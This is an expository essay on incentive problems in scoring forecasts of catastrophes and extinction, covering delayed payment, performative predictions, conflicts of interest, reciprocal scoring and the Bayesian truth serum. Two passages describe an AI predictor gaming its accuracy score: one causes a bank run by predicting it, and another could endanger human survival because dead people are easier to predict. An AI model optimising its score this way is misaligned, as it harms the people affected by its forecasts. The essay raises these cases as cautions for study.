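Suppose every forecaster believes a disaster has a 5% chance, and all but one report 5%. If the remaining forecaster reports 10%, they gain 69 points if the disaster happens and lose 5 if it doesn't, an average loss of 1.7. This lowers the expected square of the total score from 250,000 to about 248,600 for someone with 500 points, but raises it from 400 to about 600 for someone with 20. Metaculus has also stopped paying prizes below $50, which gives people whose prize would fall just under that threshold another reason to gamble.

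Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier penalty should avoid uncertain questions, even when she knows the exact probabilities. If her average is 0.09, she should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%. This makes questions about rare disasters more attractive to her, since their probabilities are usually below 10%.

### What delay does to a forecast

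Suppose an organiser will pay forecasters in 75 years, whatever happens. If they discount future money at 3% a year, $100 paid then is worth about $11 today. Payments under both outcomes lose value at the same rate, so the weight ratio is still 1 and the best report is still the forecaster's belief. But the reward for working out that belief falls by about nine tenths. For example, the seven-cent cost of reporting 0.38% instead of 3% falls to less than one cent.

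Investing the money until a question is resolved can preserve its value, but the reward for careful forecasting may still be small. Astral Codex Ten discusses a proposal for prediction markets to hold people's stakes in an index fund. At 5% growth a year, a stake would grow to 131 times its original size in a century. Correcting a 5% error in the market's price would raise that to 138 times, while putting the same effort into finding shares that grew by 6% a year would produce 339 times the original stake.

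Delay biases forecasters' reported probabilities if one answer is rewarded sooner than the other. On a question about whether an event will happen by a deadline, forecasters can be rewarded for "yes" as soon as it happens, but for "no" only at the deadline. A highly ranked user of the forecasting site CSET-Foretell described the temptation in a comment that Sempere and Lawsen quote. The question was whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The user would get a lot of points for a "yes", but could get points for a "no" only years later, when the user probably wouldn't care about them.

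The state-weight formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose that a catastrophe would come in year 10 if it came at all, that the forecaster would survive it, and that money would be worth as much afterwards as before. The organiser pays in year 10 if the catastrophe happens and in year 75 if it doesn't. At a discount rate of 3%, a dollar paid in year 10 is worth 1.03⁶⁵, or about 6.8, times as much as a dollar paid in year 75. A forecaster who believes the probability of catastrophe is 5% therefore does best to report odds of 6.8 to 19, or a probability of about 26%.

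| Annual discount rate | Best report if the catastrophe would come in year 10 | Best report if it could come in any of the 75 years with equal probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 9% | 7% |
| 3% | 26% | 16% |
| 5% | 56% | 35% |
| 7% | 81% | 61% |

A forecaster's limited lifespan further discounts later payments. If she has a 90% chance of being alive in year 10 and a 5% chance in year 75, and doesn't care what her heirs receive, the weight ratio at a 3% discount rate rises from 6.8 to about 123 and the best report rises to 87%. Damage from the catastrophe lowers the ratio. If it made money worth only a tenth as much to her, the original ratio of 6.8 would fall to 0.68 and the best report to 3.5%. For extinction the ratio is zero at any discount rate, so impatience can't offset the incentive to report 0%.

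These figures describe someone who cares only about the discounted reward. Fixing the weight of each day, as Metaculus does, doesn't remove this bias, because forecasters still receive their points sooner if the answer is "yes". An organiser can remove it by settling everything on one fixed date, even if the event happens earlier. The organiser must then choose between a distant date, which weakens the reward, and a nearer one, when the question may still be open.

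### Scoring a forecast while the question is open

Forecasters can be scored on a nearer date if they state how likely the event is to have happened by each date, instead of giving one probability for the whole period. Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the event happens by time s. An evaluator who looks at time τ can apply the Brier formula to every moment up to then and add up the results:

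penalty = ∫₀^τ [H(s) − F(s)]² ds,

where H(s) is 1 if the event has happened by time s and 0 if it hasn't. Taggart and colleagues show that this penalty is proper for the part of the forecast that covers the period up to τ. It requires no information about what happens later. There is also a logarithmic version, which uses the probability density at the time of the event if it has happened, and the forecast probability of a later date if it hasn't.

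Evaluations of forecasts must include the cases in which nothing has happened yet. Taggart and colleagues simulated the lifetimes of 10,000 products and had several imaginary forecasters predict them. One forecaster knew two of the three parts of each lifetime and the correct odds for the third. A pessimist had the same information but halved the expected length of the third part. Among the 21% of products that failed within four months, the pessimist had the lower average penalty, 0.237 against 0.315. When the evaluation covered every product for six months, including those still working, the first forecaster had the lower average penalty, 0.232 against 0.275.

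Whether an evaluator can score a forecast also depends on its form. An evaluator can score the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of the event, but not the forecaster's average date for it. Two forecasters could agree completely about the next ten years and still give very different average dates because they disagree about the next thousand.

For a catastrophe that leaves survivors, an organiser could use this method to pay forecasters after ten years instead of 75, but ten years would reveal little about whose forecast was better. A forecaster who puts the risk at 5% over 75 years, spread evenly, gives about 0.7% for the first ten. A decade without a catastrophe is almost as likely under that forecast as under one of 0.07%.

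Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, propose a time-weighted Brier score, which counts late mistakes more heavily than early ones. Forecasting usually gets easier as a deadline approaches, so they argue that late mistakes reveal more about a person's ability. The score multiplies each day's penalty by a weight, then divides the total by the sum of the weights. In the version they recommend, day 1 has a weight of 1, day 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A person who makes no forecast on a day receives the penalty for a forecast of 50%.

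The new score was tested on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. Superforecasters working in teams had a larger advantage under it than under the ordinary Brier score, but the small benefits of probability training and of putting ordinary forecasters in teams disappeared.

The score is strictly proper if the weights are fixed in advance. But the formula divides by the weights of the days on which the question was open, so if the question closes as soon as the event happens, the score has a worse version of the problem that Sempere and Lawsen found. In their example of a deal that could happen only after two weeks, each early day would count about 630 times as much after a "yes" as after a "no", and a forecaster who believes 10% would maximize their expected score by reporting nearly 99%. Dividing by the weights of all the scheduled days would correct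 this.

Rising weights also reward accuracy most when it may be least useful. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge the objection that decisions often depend on early forecasts, but reply that an early forecast helps consistently only if it comes from foresight rather than luck. This reply supports using their score to choose forecasters. It supports less strongly using the score for a question such as extinction by 2100, because forecasts that could help prevent extinction have to come decades before the days that get the most weight.

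## Forecasts that influence the risk they describe

An early forecast of a catastrophe is useful because people can act on it, but if they prevent the catastrophe, the forecast looks wrong. The usual proofs about scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't change the probability of the event it predicts. Researchers call a forecast "performative" if it does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising COVID-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down. A warning can also cause the event, as when people hear that a bank may fail and rush to withdraw their money.

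### Forecasts that stay true once published

Suppose that the risk of a deadly pandemic is 6% if the published forecast is zero, and that each percentage point in the forecast prompts precautions that lower the risk by a fifth of a point. Publishing a forecast of r then produces an actual risk of

f(r) = 0.06 − 0.2r.

Suppose f gives the risk of catastrophe that results from each published forecast. The risk is 4.8% if the forecaster publishes 6%, 5.2% if they publish 4%, and 5% if they publish 5%. Only the 5% forecast is still correct after people react to it, which makes it a fixed point of f. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because a fixed point matches what the forecaster believes after making the forecast.

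Sometimes no forecast can match the risk that results from publishing it. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast risk of an outbreak is above 50%, distancing always prevents an outbreak, and an outbreak always happens without it. Any forecast above 50% makes the true risk zero, and any other forecast makes it 100%. If the risk instead changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast always matches the risk it produces, and several may.

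### Why proper scores stop rewarding honesty

In the pandemic example, a forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score shouldn't report the self-consistent 5%.

| Published forecast | Actual risk | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 0.0600 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 0.0475 |
| 11.4% | 3.7% | 0.0417 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 0.0520 |

The best report, r, is 11.4%, about three times the resulting risk, q. Reporting 11.4% instead of 5% adds about 0.006 to the penalty for misreporting, (r − q)², but reduces q(1 − q), the penalty that even an honest forecaster expects, by about 0.012. This second penalty falls because the higher forecast makes the pandemic less likely and therefore easier to predict.

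If warnings make an unlikely event more likely, forecasters have an incentive to understate its probability. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this as "drift", in which the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If it moves a twentieth of the way, a forecaster who initially believes the probability is 5% minimises the expected Brier penalty by reporting 2.5%. If it moves a tenth of the way, the same forecaster's best report is zero. Chan's other model is "reversion", in which a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain. For example, voters may stay at home because they hear that their candidate is sure to win. Forecasters then do best to overstate the probability of unlikely events. Chan proves that under both models no strictly proper score makes the original probability the best report, unless that probability is 0%,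 50% or 100%.

Oesterheld and colleagues allow the forecast to affect the outcome in many other ways, and show that the best report is almost never self-consistent. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts a bank run and readers react. The probability of a run is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%. But if the system announces that a run is certain, the chance of one rises to 94.6% and the expected penalty falls to 0.054. The system gets its best score by causing the run.

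For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the forecaster's best report as close to self-consistency as the organiser likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome. But the organiser might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, and only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to self-consistency.

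A forecaster can still reach a self-consistent forecast by reacting to the latest published number instead of trying to influence the outcome. In the pandemic example, a forecaster who first publishes 6% sees that the risk is now 4.8% and publishes that, then 5.04%, then 4.99%. A prediction market with many small traders should also settle close to a self-consistent price, because no single trader has enough influence to gain from moving the outcome.

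Chan instead proposes paying forecasters a flat fee and fining them if an audit shows that they misreported their beliefs. An auditor might, for instance, examine a firm's internal documents. The scheme would work even for forecasts of extinction, since the organiser can pay the fee and impose any fine before the event. But the auditor needs evidence of what the forecaster believed, and Chan concedes that a misreported forecast may look as plausible as an honest one.

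Forecasters who care only about their score don't gain from influencing the risk of extinction. They can be penalized only if they survive, and reporting 0% already avoids any penalty in that case. An AI system trained to predict accurately might have different incentives, because its score need not depend on anyone being alive. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats a warning that such a system could in the worst case threaten human survival, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

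### Forecasting each possible response

Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. In their example, the forecaster says that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Both statements remain true after they are published. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several emissions scenarios. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed responses, and if nothing else influences both the response and the outcome.

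Ordinary scoring rules can reward dishonesty when forecasts influence the response to a risk, because the organiser can check only the forecast for the response that people chose. Suppose a disaster has a 4% chance of happening without a precaution and a 1% chance with it, and the government will pay for the precaution only if it lowers the risk by at least five percentage points. An honest forecaster reports 4% and 1%, the government does nothing, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.038. If the forecaster instead reports 6% and 1%, the government takes the precaution, so the false 6% is never tested and the expected penalty is 0.010.

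Boeken and colleagues prove that this is a general problem and offer two solutions. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the government. The government must first put numbers on its values, such as how much it would spend to avoid a given loss. It can also add a bonus for accuracy, as long as the bonus is too small to make the forecaster prefer a worse decision. The other solution is to estimate q(1 − q) and subtract it from the Brier penalty, so that forecasters gain nothing by steering people towards predictable outcomes. This requires at least two observed outcomes for each response, so it could suit floods in many similar towns but not a single global catastrophe.

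Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and paying each one the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores. If the government takes the precaution, the question becomes easier for every forecaster, so none of them gains an advantage by prompting it. In one version, the government believes the most favourable forecast for each option, so a forecaster who exaggerates the danger of doing nothing can't change the decision if a rival honestly reports a 4% risk. Hudson's main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is far from true of existential risks.

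### When the forecaster wants a particular decision

Forecasters may also care about what the decision-maker chooses. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor choosing between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may receive a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

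Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the chance of rain is at least 30%, and the forecaster believes it is 25%. If the mayor pays up to $100 for accuracy under the Brier score, reporting 30% costs the forecaster an average of 0.05² × $100, or 25 cents. A $1 kickback is enough to make the lie worthwhile. The accuracy prize would have to exceed $400,000 to outweigh a $1,000 kickback.

Rare events require a larger prize. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% but reports 3% loses, on average, only 0.0004 of the prize, so the prize would have to be $2.5 million to offset a $1,000 benefit from misreporting. A research grant or a job can be worth far more than $1,000. Someone whose funding depends on public concern about a risk therefore has a reason to overstate it, and someone whose employer would face new regulations has a reason to understate it.

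A forecaster may also exaggerate to save lives. In the pandemic example, publishing 15% instead of 5% would lower the risk from 5% to 3%. However, if readers learn to expect exaggeration, they will discount later warnings, including honest ones.

Boutilier proposes subtracting from the forecaster's pay whatever benefit the forecaster gets from the decision. A strictly proper scoring rule then works as usual, but the organiser has to know the benefit quite precisely. With a $100 Brier prize, one dollar of uncertainty about the benefit of each decision could make it worthwhile to misreport by up to ten percentage points. A misreport of that size matters little to a mayor who is almost indifferent between the park and the hall, but it could turn a 1% risk into a reported 11%. It is also hard to see how an organiser could put a dollar value on a researcher's wish for a law to pass.

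### Reputation among professional forecasters

Economists have studied such motives mainly in people who forecast economic growth and company profits. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compare a theory in which forecasters want to seem well informed with one in which they compete for a prize for the most accurate forecast.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 3%, but a forecaster's private research points to 5%. If the two sources are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 4%. Clients who assume she is honest will infer that her research pointed to 5% and later compare that figure with actual growth. She expects growth of 4%, so she would rather they thought her research had pointed to 4%, which she can achieve by forecasting 3.5%. Wanting to seem well informed therefore gives her a reason to move her forecast towards the consensus.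 Once clients expect this, they can't trust her exact number, and she can credibly tell them only roughly what she knows. A winner-takes-all contest has the opposite effect because it rewards exaggeration.

The handbook chapter *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) adds that forecasters who cared only about reputation would repeat the prevailing view if nobody could ever observe the outcome. Someone forecasting extinction is close to that situation. The direction of the distortion would then depend on the audience, so the same person might give a low number among sceptics and a high one among worried people.

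Marinovic and colleagues also analysed 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. They estimate that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, when an honest forecaster would have given it 0.13. This fits both the contest theory and simple overconfidence. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise their forecasts too much, which either strategy or overconfidence could also explain. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters make more radical and less accurate forecasts as they become older and better established, and attributed this to reputation.

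Laboratory experiments can control what forecasters know. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani paid participants for seeming well informed. Participants were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected them to be truthful. The theory predicts both results, although some of the participants' behaviour didn't fit it.

Research on stock analysts gives clearer evidence of how forecasts affect careers. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that optimistic analysts were more likely to make favourable career moves than equally accurate colleagues. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering shares that their own firm had helped to sell. This doesn't prove that anyone lied, because brokerages that promote optimists will end up with many of them even if all are sincere.

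Comparing the same analyst's forecasts for different companies helps separate the two explanations. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* reports that when analysts covered banks that might later employ them, their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic. The same analysts didn't show this pattern for other banks, so general optimism can't explain it. In *Anonymous Forecasts*, Lin studied a change at Thomson Reuters that made some analysts anonymous. Their forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate than those of analysts still named.

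Anonymity may have less effect if forecasters also publish under their own names. Marinovic and colleagues report that economists often give anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication.

### Allegations about AI risk estimates

Critics have alleged that estimates of the risk from AI are too high. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says that a high "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe) has become a way for AI safety researchers to signal identity and commitment. It does not measure how many people report a number they don't believe.

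The essay also argues that scoring rules encourage high estimates of rare risks. It compares a forecaster who always reports the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. By its calculation, the first would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. A good record on everyday questions therefore can't rule out large overestimates of tiny risks.

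The essay also claims that a forecaster with only a range in mind should choose the high end, because the logarithmic score penalizes a report of zero so heavily. But under a strictly proper score, the average of the range has the best expected score. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report 0.505%, which is their honest overall estimate. The heavy penalty also does not apply after extinction.

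Others have suspected some forecasters, including some Metaculus users and the XPT's superforecasters, of understating the risk, but there is equally little direct evidence of this. The findings on banking analysts are a reason to ask whether people who hope to work for AI companies also adjust their forecasts, but don't show that any of them do.

### Selection into risk research

Specialists' estimates can be high even if they all report their beliefs honestly. The same essay points out that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and suggests that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting.

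Suppose half of 1,000 students think AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other half think it has a 1% chance. If 20% of the worried students and 2% of the others go on to study the risk, the field will have 100 worried researchers and 10 unworried ones. Their average estimate will be 9.2%, compared with 5.5% among all the students, even if everybody is honest. No scoring rule can correct this difference, because each report already equals the person's belief.

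Selection doesn't show that the researchers are wrong. Some may have entered the field because they examined the evidence and found it alarming. People who stay out are also a selected group, and some may have dismissed the risk without studying it.

Researchers could look for misreporting by asking the same people for one forecast under their own names and another in a truly anonymous survey. Selection would affect both answers equally, so a consistent gap would suggest that reputation was influencing the named forecasts. To measure selection, they could record students' estimates before they chose a career, then compare the estimates of those who later joined the field with the estimates of those who didn't.

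## Scoring forecasters against each other instead of the outcome

An organiser can avoid having to pay after a catastrophe by scoring forecasters against one another and paying them straight away. Suppose the organiser pays next week, according to how close each forecast of extinction by 2100 came to other people's forecasts. The forecasters will almost certainly be alive to spend the money, so a report of 0% has no built-in advantage, and the payment comes too soon for discounting to matter. But forecasters now earn money for predicting what other people will say, a skill researchers call intersubjective accuracy, and reporting their honest beliefs may not be the best way to do that.

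The simplest scheme rewards people for giving the same answer. Lehmann describes a computer game from 2004 in which two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species. Similarly, someone with unusual knowledge about a catastrophe has a reason to give the usual answer.

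### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters try to match a group of people with excellent records:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two separate teams.
2. The members of each team share their research and arguments, and each member submits a forecast.
3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each team.
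4. Each forecaster receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their own forecast and the other team's median.

Let m be the other team's median, which the forecaster doesn't know in advance. The expected penalty for a report of r is

E[(r − m)²] = (r − E[m])² + Var(m).

The forecaster's report can't change the second term, so the best report is E[m], the average value the forecaster expects for the other team's median. This equals the forecaster's own belief, q, only if they expect the other team's median to average q. Someone who believes 5% but expects the other team to say 2% should report 2%. Under a Brier score paid in 2100, the same person would do best to report 0%.

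As with the Brier score, reporting 0.38% when the target is 3% incurs almost no penalty. An organiser could instead measure the distance between the log odds of the report and the target, which would penalise this error about as heavily as reporting 11% when the target is 50%. But this could also make the best report much lower. If a forecaster thinks the other team's median is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, their best report falls from about 5%, the average of the two, to about 1%.

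### Anna, Bob and Charlie

People can also agree on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without any research, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They don't know each other's strategies, and each wins a large prize if all three give the same number.

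An equilibrium is a set of forecasts that nobody can improve on by changing only their own. The three forecasters can win the prize in three equilibria, where they all enter 0, 100 million, or 500 million. Agreeing on 0 earns the same prize as agreeing on 500 million and takes no work.

Karger and colleagues remove the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three will, though they needn't know who. They also assume that everyone who does the modelling expects the others who do it to reach the same number, and that the prize is large enough to justify the effort. Because Anna will enter 500 million, no other number can win the prize.

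Karger and colleagues conclude that only the high-effort equilibrium remains, which is slightly too strong. If Bob and Charlie both enter 0, nobody wins and they earn nothing, but neither can change that by switching alone, so this is also an equilibrium.

When the target is a team's median, more than half of each team must be diligent, and each team must expect this of the other. If 24 of the 25 people on Anna's team enter 0, their median is 0 however diligent the 25th is, and the other team scores best by also entering 0. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the same danger, that good forecasters would correctly predict a weak majority's weak answer and everyone would converge on it. Karger and colleagues try to avoid this by recruiting superforecasters, who know each other's reputation for accuracy.

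### The pull of a number that everyone knows

Even diligent forecasters may not report what they believe. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about the truth as well as the prize. If θ is the best possible forecast and m is the average of the other forecasts, the forecaster's total penalty, apart from the cost of the research, is

α(r − θ)² + π(r − m)²,

where α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best report is a weighted average of two expectations:

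r = (αE[θ] + πE[m]) / (α + π).

In the model, each forecaster's only information is an unbiased piece of private evidence about θ. She expects the others' evidence to agree with hers on average, so her expectation of their forecasts is the same as her expectation of θ, and she reports her honest estimate.

This result changes if the forecasters also share some public information. Suppose everyone has read that the risk of extinction is 1%, one forecaster's own research points to 5%, and she considers the two sources equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3%. She expects other people's research to point to 3% on average, and if they average that with the published 1%, their honest forecasts will be about 2%. To win the prize, she should report 2%. But if the others reason the same way, she should expect them to report 1.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. Forecasters who care only about the prize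 end up reporting the published 1%, whatever their own research found.

If the forecasters all care equally about the truth and the prize, the process stops at about 2.3% for this forecaster. Sharing research within a team also helps. Suppose a team's combined research points to 5% and is nine times as reliable as the published number. An honest member then reports 4.6% and expects an honest opposing team to report about 4.2%.

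Karger and colleagues recommend large teams partly because a forecaster who has found an obscure article might otherwise ignore it, expecting the other team to miss it. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to 61%. An expert who knows something confidential about biological weapons may be unable to share it even with their own team, so a larger team wouldn't help.

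Forecasters could also cheat by learning the other team's median from a friend on that team and copying it. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous, monitoring discussions, and using more than two teams. To discourage laziness, they would require forecasters to contribute visibly to the discussions and hold contests for the best written explanations. These precautions would be harder to enforce among specialists in extinction risk, many of whom may already know each other and have published estimates.

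### Proxy scoring

In proxy scoring, the target is a crowd's combined forecast, usually the average. If the average is m, the Brier version of the penalty is

m(1 − r)² + (1 − m)r² = (r − m)² + m(1 − m).

As in reciprocal scoring, the forecaster does best to report her expected value of m. This equals her own belief if she thinks the crowd is unbiased and knows more than she does. That view is reasonable on many questions, because crowd averages are usually more accurate than individual forecasts. But according to Lehmann, the researchers who proposed proxy scoring in 2017 acknowledged that it doesn't fully guarantee honest reports.

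Under reciprocal scoring, each team tries to guess what the other will guess. Proxy scoring, which scores forecasters against a crowd's forecast, can avoid this if the crowd has a separate reason to be honest. In a tournament about elections, an organiser can pay the crowd for accuracy once the results are in. Nobody can do this for extinction, but an organiser could pay one panel a flat fee for its opinions and score everyone else against the panel. The flat fee would give the panel no reason to guess what others think, but it also wouldn't reward careful research.

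The choice of crowd also affects what forecasters report. An expert who believes that AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction, and who expects a panel of superforecasters to say 0.38%, should expect the best score from reporting 0.38%. If the organiser uses a panel of experts instead, a superforecaster has an incentive to raise their forecast to match the experts' figure. In each case, the two groups appear to agree even though their beliefs haven't changed.

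### Study 1: 1,284 online participants

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check within weeks. In June 2021, they recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and kept 1,284 after excluding people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave illogical answers. In ten tasks, participants forecast values for June 30, such as the number of COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. For each, they gave a middle estimate and four other numbers to show their uncertainty.

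Everyone received $5, and five people in each group won $100. The control group's winners were drawn at random. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters.

The errors in the table are medians, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better, and the control group's own medians are negative because a few very large errors raised its average.

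| Group | People | Error in middle estimate | Error across all five numbers | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The reciprocal group's middle estimates, the main measure, were significantly more accurate than the control group's and about as accurate as the Brier group's. Across all five numbers, the Brier group had a small but statistically significant advantage (p = 0.03). This may partly reflect a flaw in the second measure, which sums the squared distances between the outcome and each number. A forecaster would minimise the expected total by entering the same number five times, so the measure favours narrow ranges even when a wide one is justified. The Brier group's typical ranges were narrower than the reciprocal group's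 on eight questions and equally wide on two.

Lehmann objects that the experiment tested something closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. The participants predicted a separate panel of superforecasters, rather than another team that was also predicting them. They probably expected the superforecasters to be much closer to the truth than themselves, so they had a stronger incentive to look for the truth than if they had been predicting people like themselves. Skilled forecasters might also be better at colluding, or less willing to share what they know.

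The instructions strengthened this incentive by telling the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people try harder when an organiser compares them with a respected panel. It doesn't show whether two teams would avoid settling on a familiar but mistaken number, especially when a question has little public data and won't be resolved for decades.

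### Study 2: thirteen pandemic policies

In the second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They also asked how many would die under each of 11 policies, such as closing schools or requiring masks, and under each of two combinations of policies, if the government adopted them immediately. The tournament lasted two weeks, and forecasters worked alone for the first four days.

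The teams ranked the policies similarly by how many lives each would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. Both thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would be most effective. The forecasters' combined estimates implied that this combination would save more than 40,000 lives.

Later research supported some of the rankings. The forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people as the second least effective policy, and an analysis of 114 European areas by Sharma and colleagues also found that restrictions on large gatherings had little effect. But other studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, the forecasters' favourite single policy. Astral Codex Ten says that agreement with the research wouldn't be very impressive, because forecasters may simply look up the best paper and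 repeat its results.

The forecasts of total deaths show that a skilled group can be wrong together. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. Almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded a forecaster for sharing these underestimates and penalised one who expected the true numbers.

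Nineteen forecasters completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports had differed from their beliefs by an average of 15%. Four of the 19 mentioned suspecting the other team of bias, and three thought they might have information the other team lacked. The departures were modest, but these forecasters had no famous estimate of each policy's effect to copy, whereas forecasters of extinction often have one.

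### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a scheme in 2004 that pays people for holding views that are more common than others expect. The Bayesian truth serum asks each person two questions: what they think, and what share of other people will give each answer. The main part of the payment is

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second payment uses a logarithmic score to reward accurate predictions of the shares.

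Suppose an organiser asks many forecasters whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is at least 1%. Before considering the question, they all think it equally likely that 40% or 10% of forecasters will conclude "yes". Someone who then concludes "yes" treats that conclusion as evidence about the others. Their probability that the share is 40% rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, so they predict that 34% of forecasters will say "yes". For someone who concludes "no", that probability falls to 40%, so they predict that 22% will say "yes".

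If everyone is honest, the information scores are as follows.

| Actual share who believe "yes" | Score for answering "yes" | Score for answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | −0.83 | 0.16 |

A person who believes "yes" expects an average score of 0.17 for answering "yes" and −0.12 for answering "no". A person who believes "no" expects 0.02 for answering "no" and −0.33 for answering "yes". Both expect a higher score for answering honestly, even though most people disagree with the first person. The serum can therefore encourage people to report minority views that reciprocal scoring would discourage.

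This protection depends on people not knowing in advance how others will answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to training language models, notes two conditions that Prelec identified as shrinking the reward for honesty towards zero. The first is public information about how common each answer is. If a published survey had convinced everyone that 40% of forecasters would say "yes", the actual and predicted shares would be equal and both answers would score zero. Surveys of extinction risk, including the XPT, provide such information. The second is that people give the same answer for different reasons. One person may say "yes" because of AI and another because of engineered pandemics, so neither answer reveals much about the other person's evidence.

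The serum also requires a fixed list of answers, such as 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and enough respondents to measure how often each is chosen. Lehmann describes an application to energy prices in which experts chose between ranges. Those who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 51% received high scores, but those who predicted 26–50% received a negative score. A sensible reward for accuracy wouldn't penalise the middle range while rewarding the ranges on either side.

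Most experiments have not tested whether people respond to the serum's formula. Researchers usually tell participants only that honest answers will earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". It often works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. A third group, who also answered hypothetically but believed the scoring rewarded honesty, said they would give 47%.

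Weaver and Prelec also ran an experiment without this assurance. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included some invented ones, and they saw their score after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the experiment went on, which suggests they learned from the scores themselves. Forecasters of extinction could receive similar feedback within days, but nobody could check whether it made them more accurate.

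A promise to forecasters that honesty always earns the most may be false, because it holds only if the other forecasters are honest and the assumptions about their beliefs are correct. Experienced forecasters are likely to read the rules and notice this.

### Peer prediction

In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, each person gives only one answer. The organiser uses it to calculate what that person should expect someone else to say. Lehmann gives the example of a journal where 20% of the papers received are good. A reviewer has a 40% chance of liking a good paper and a 10% chance of liking a bad one, so reviewers like 16% of papers overall.

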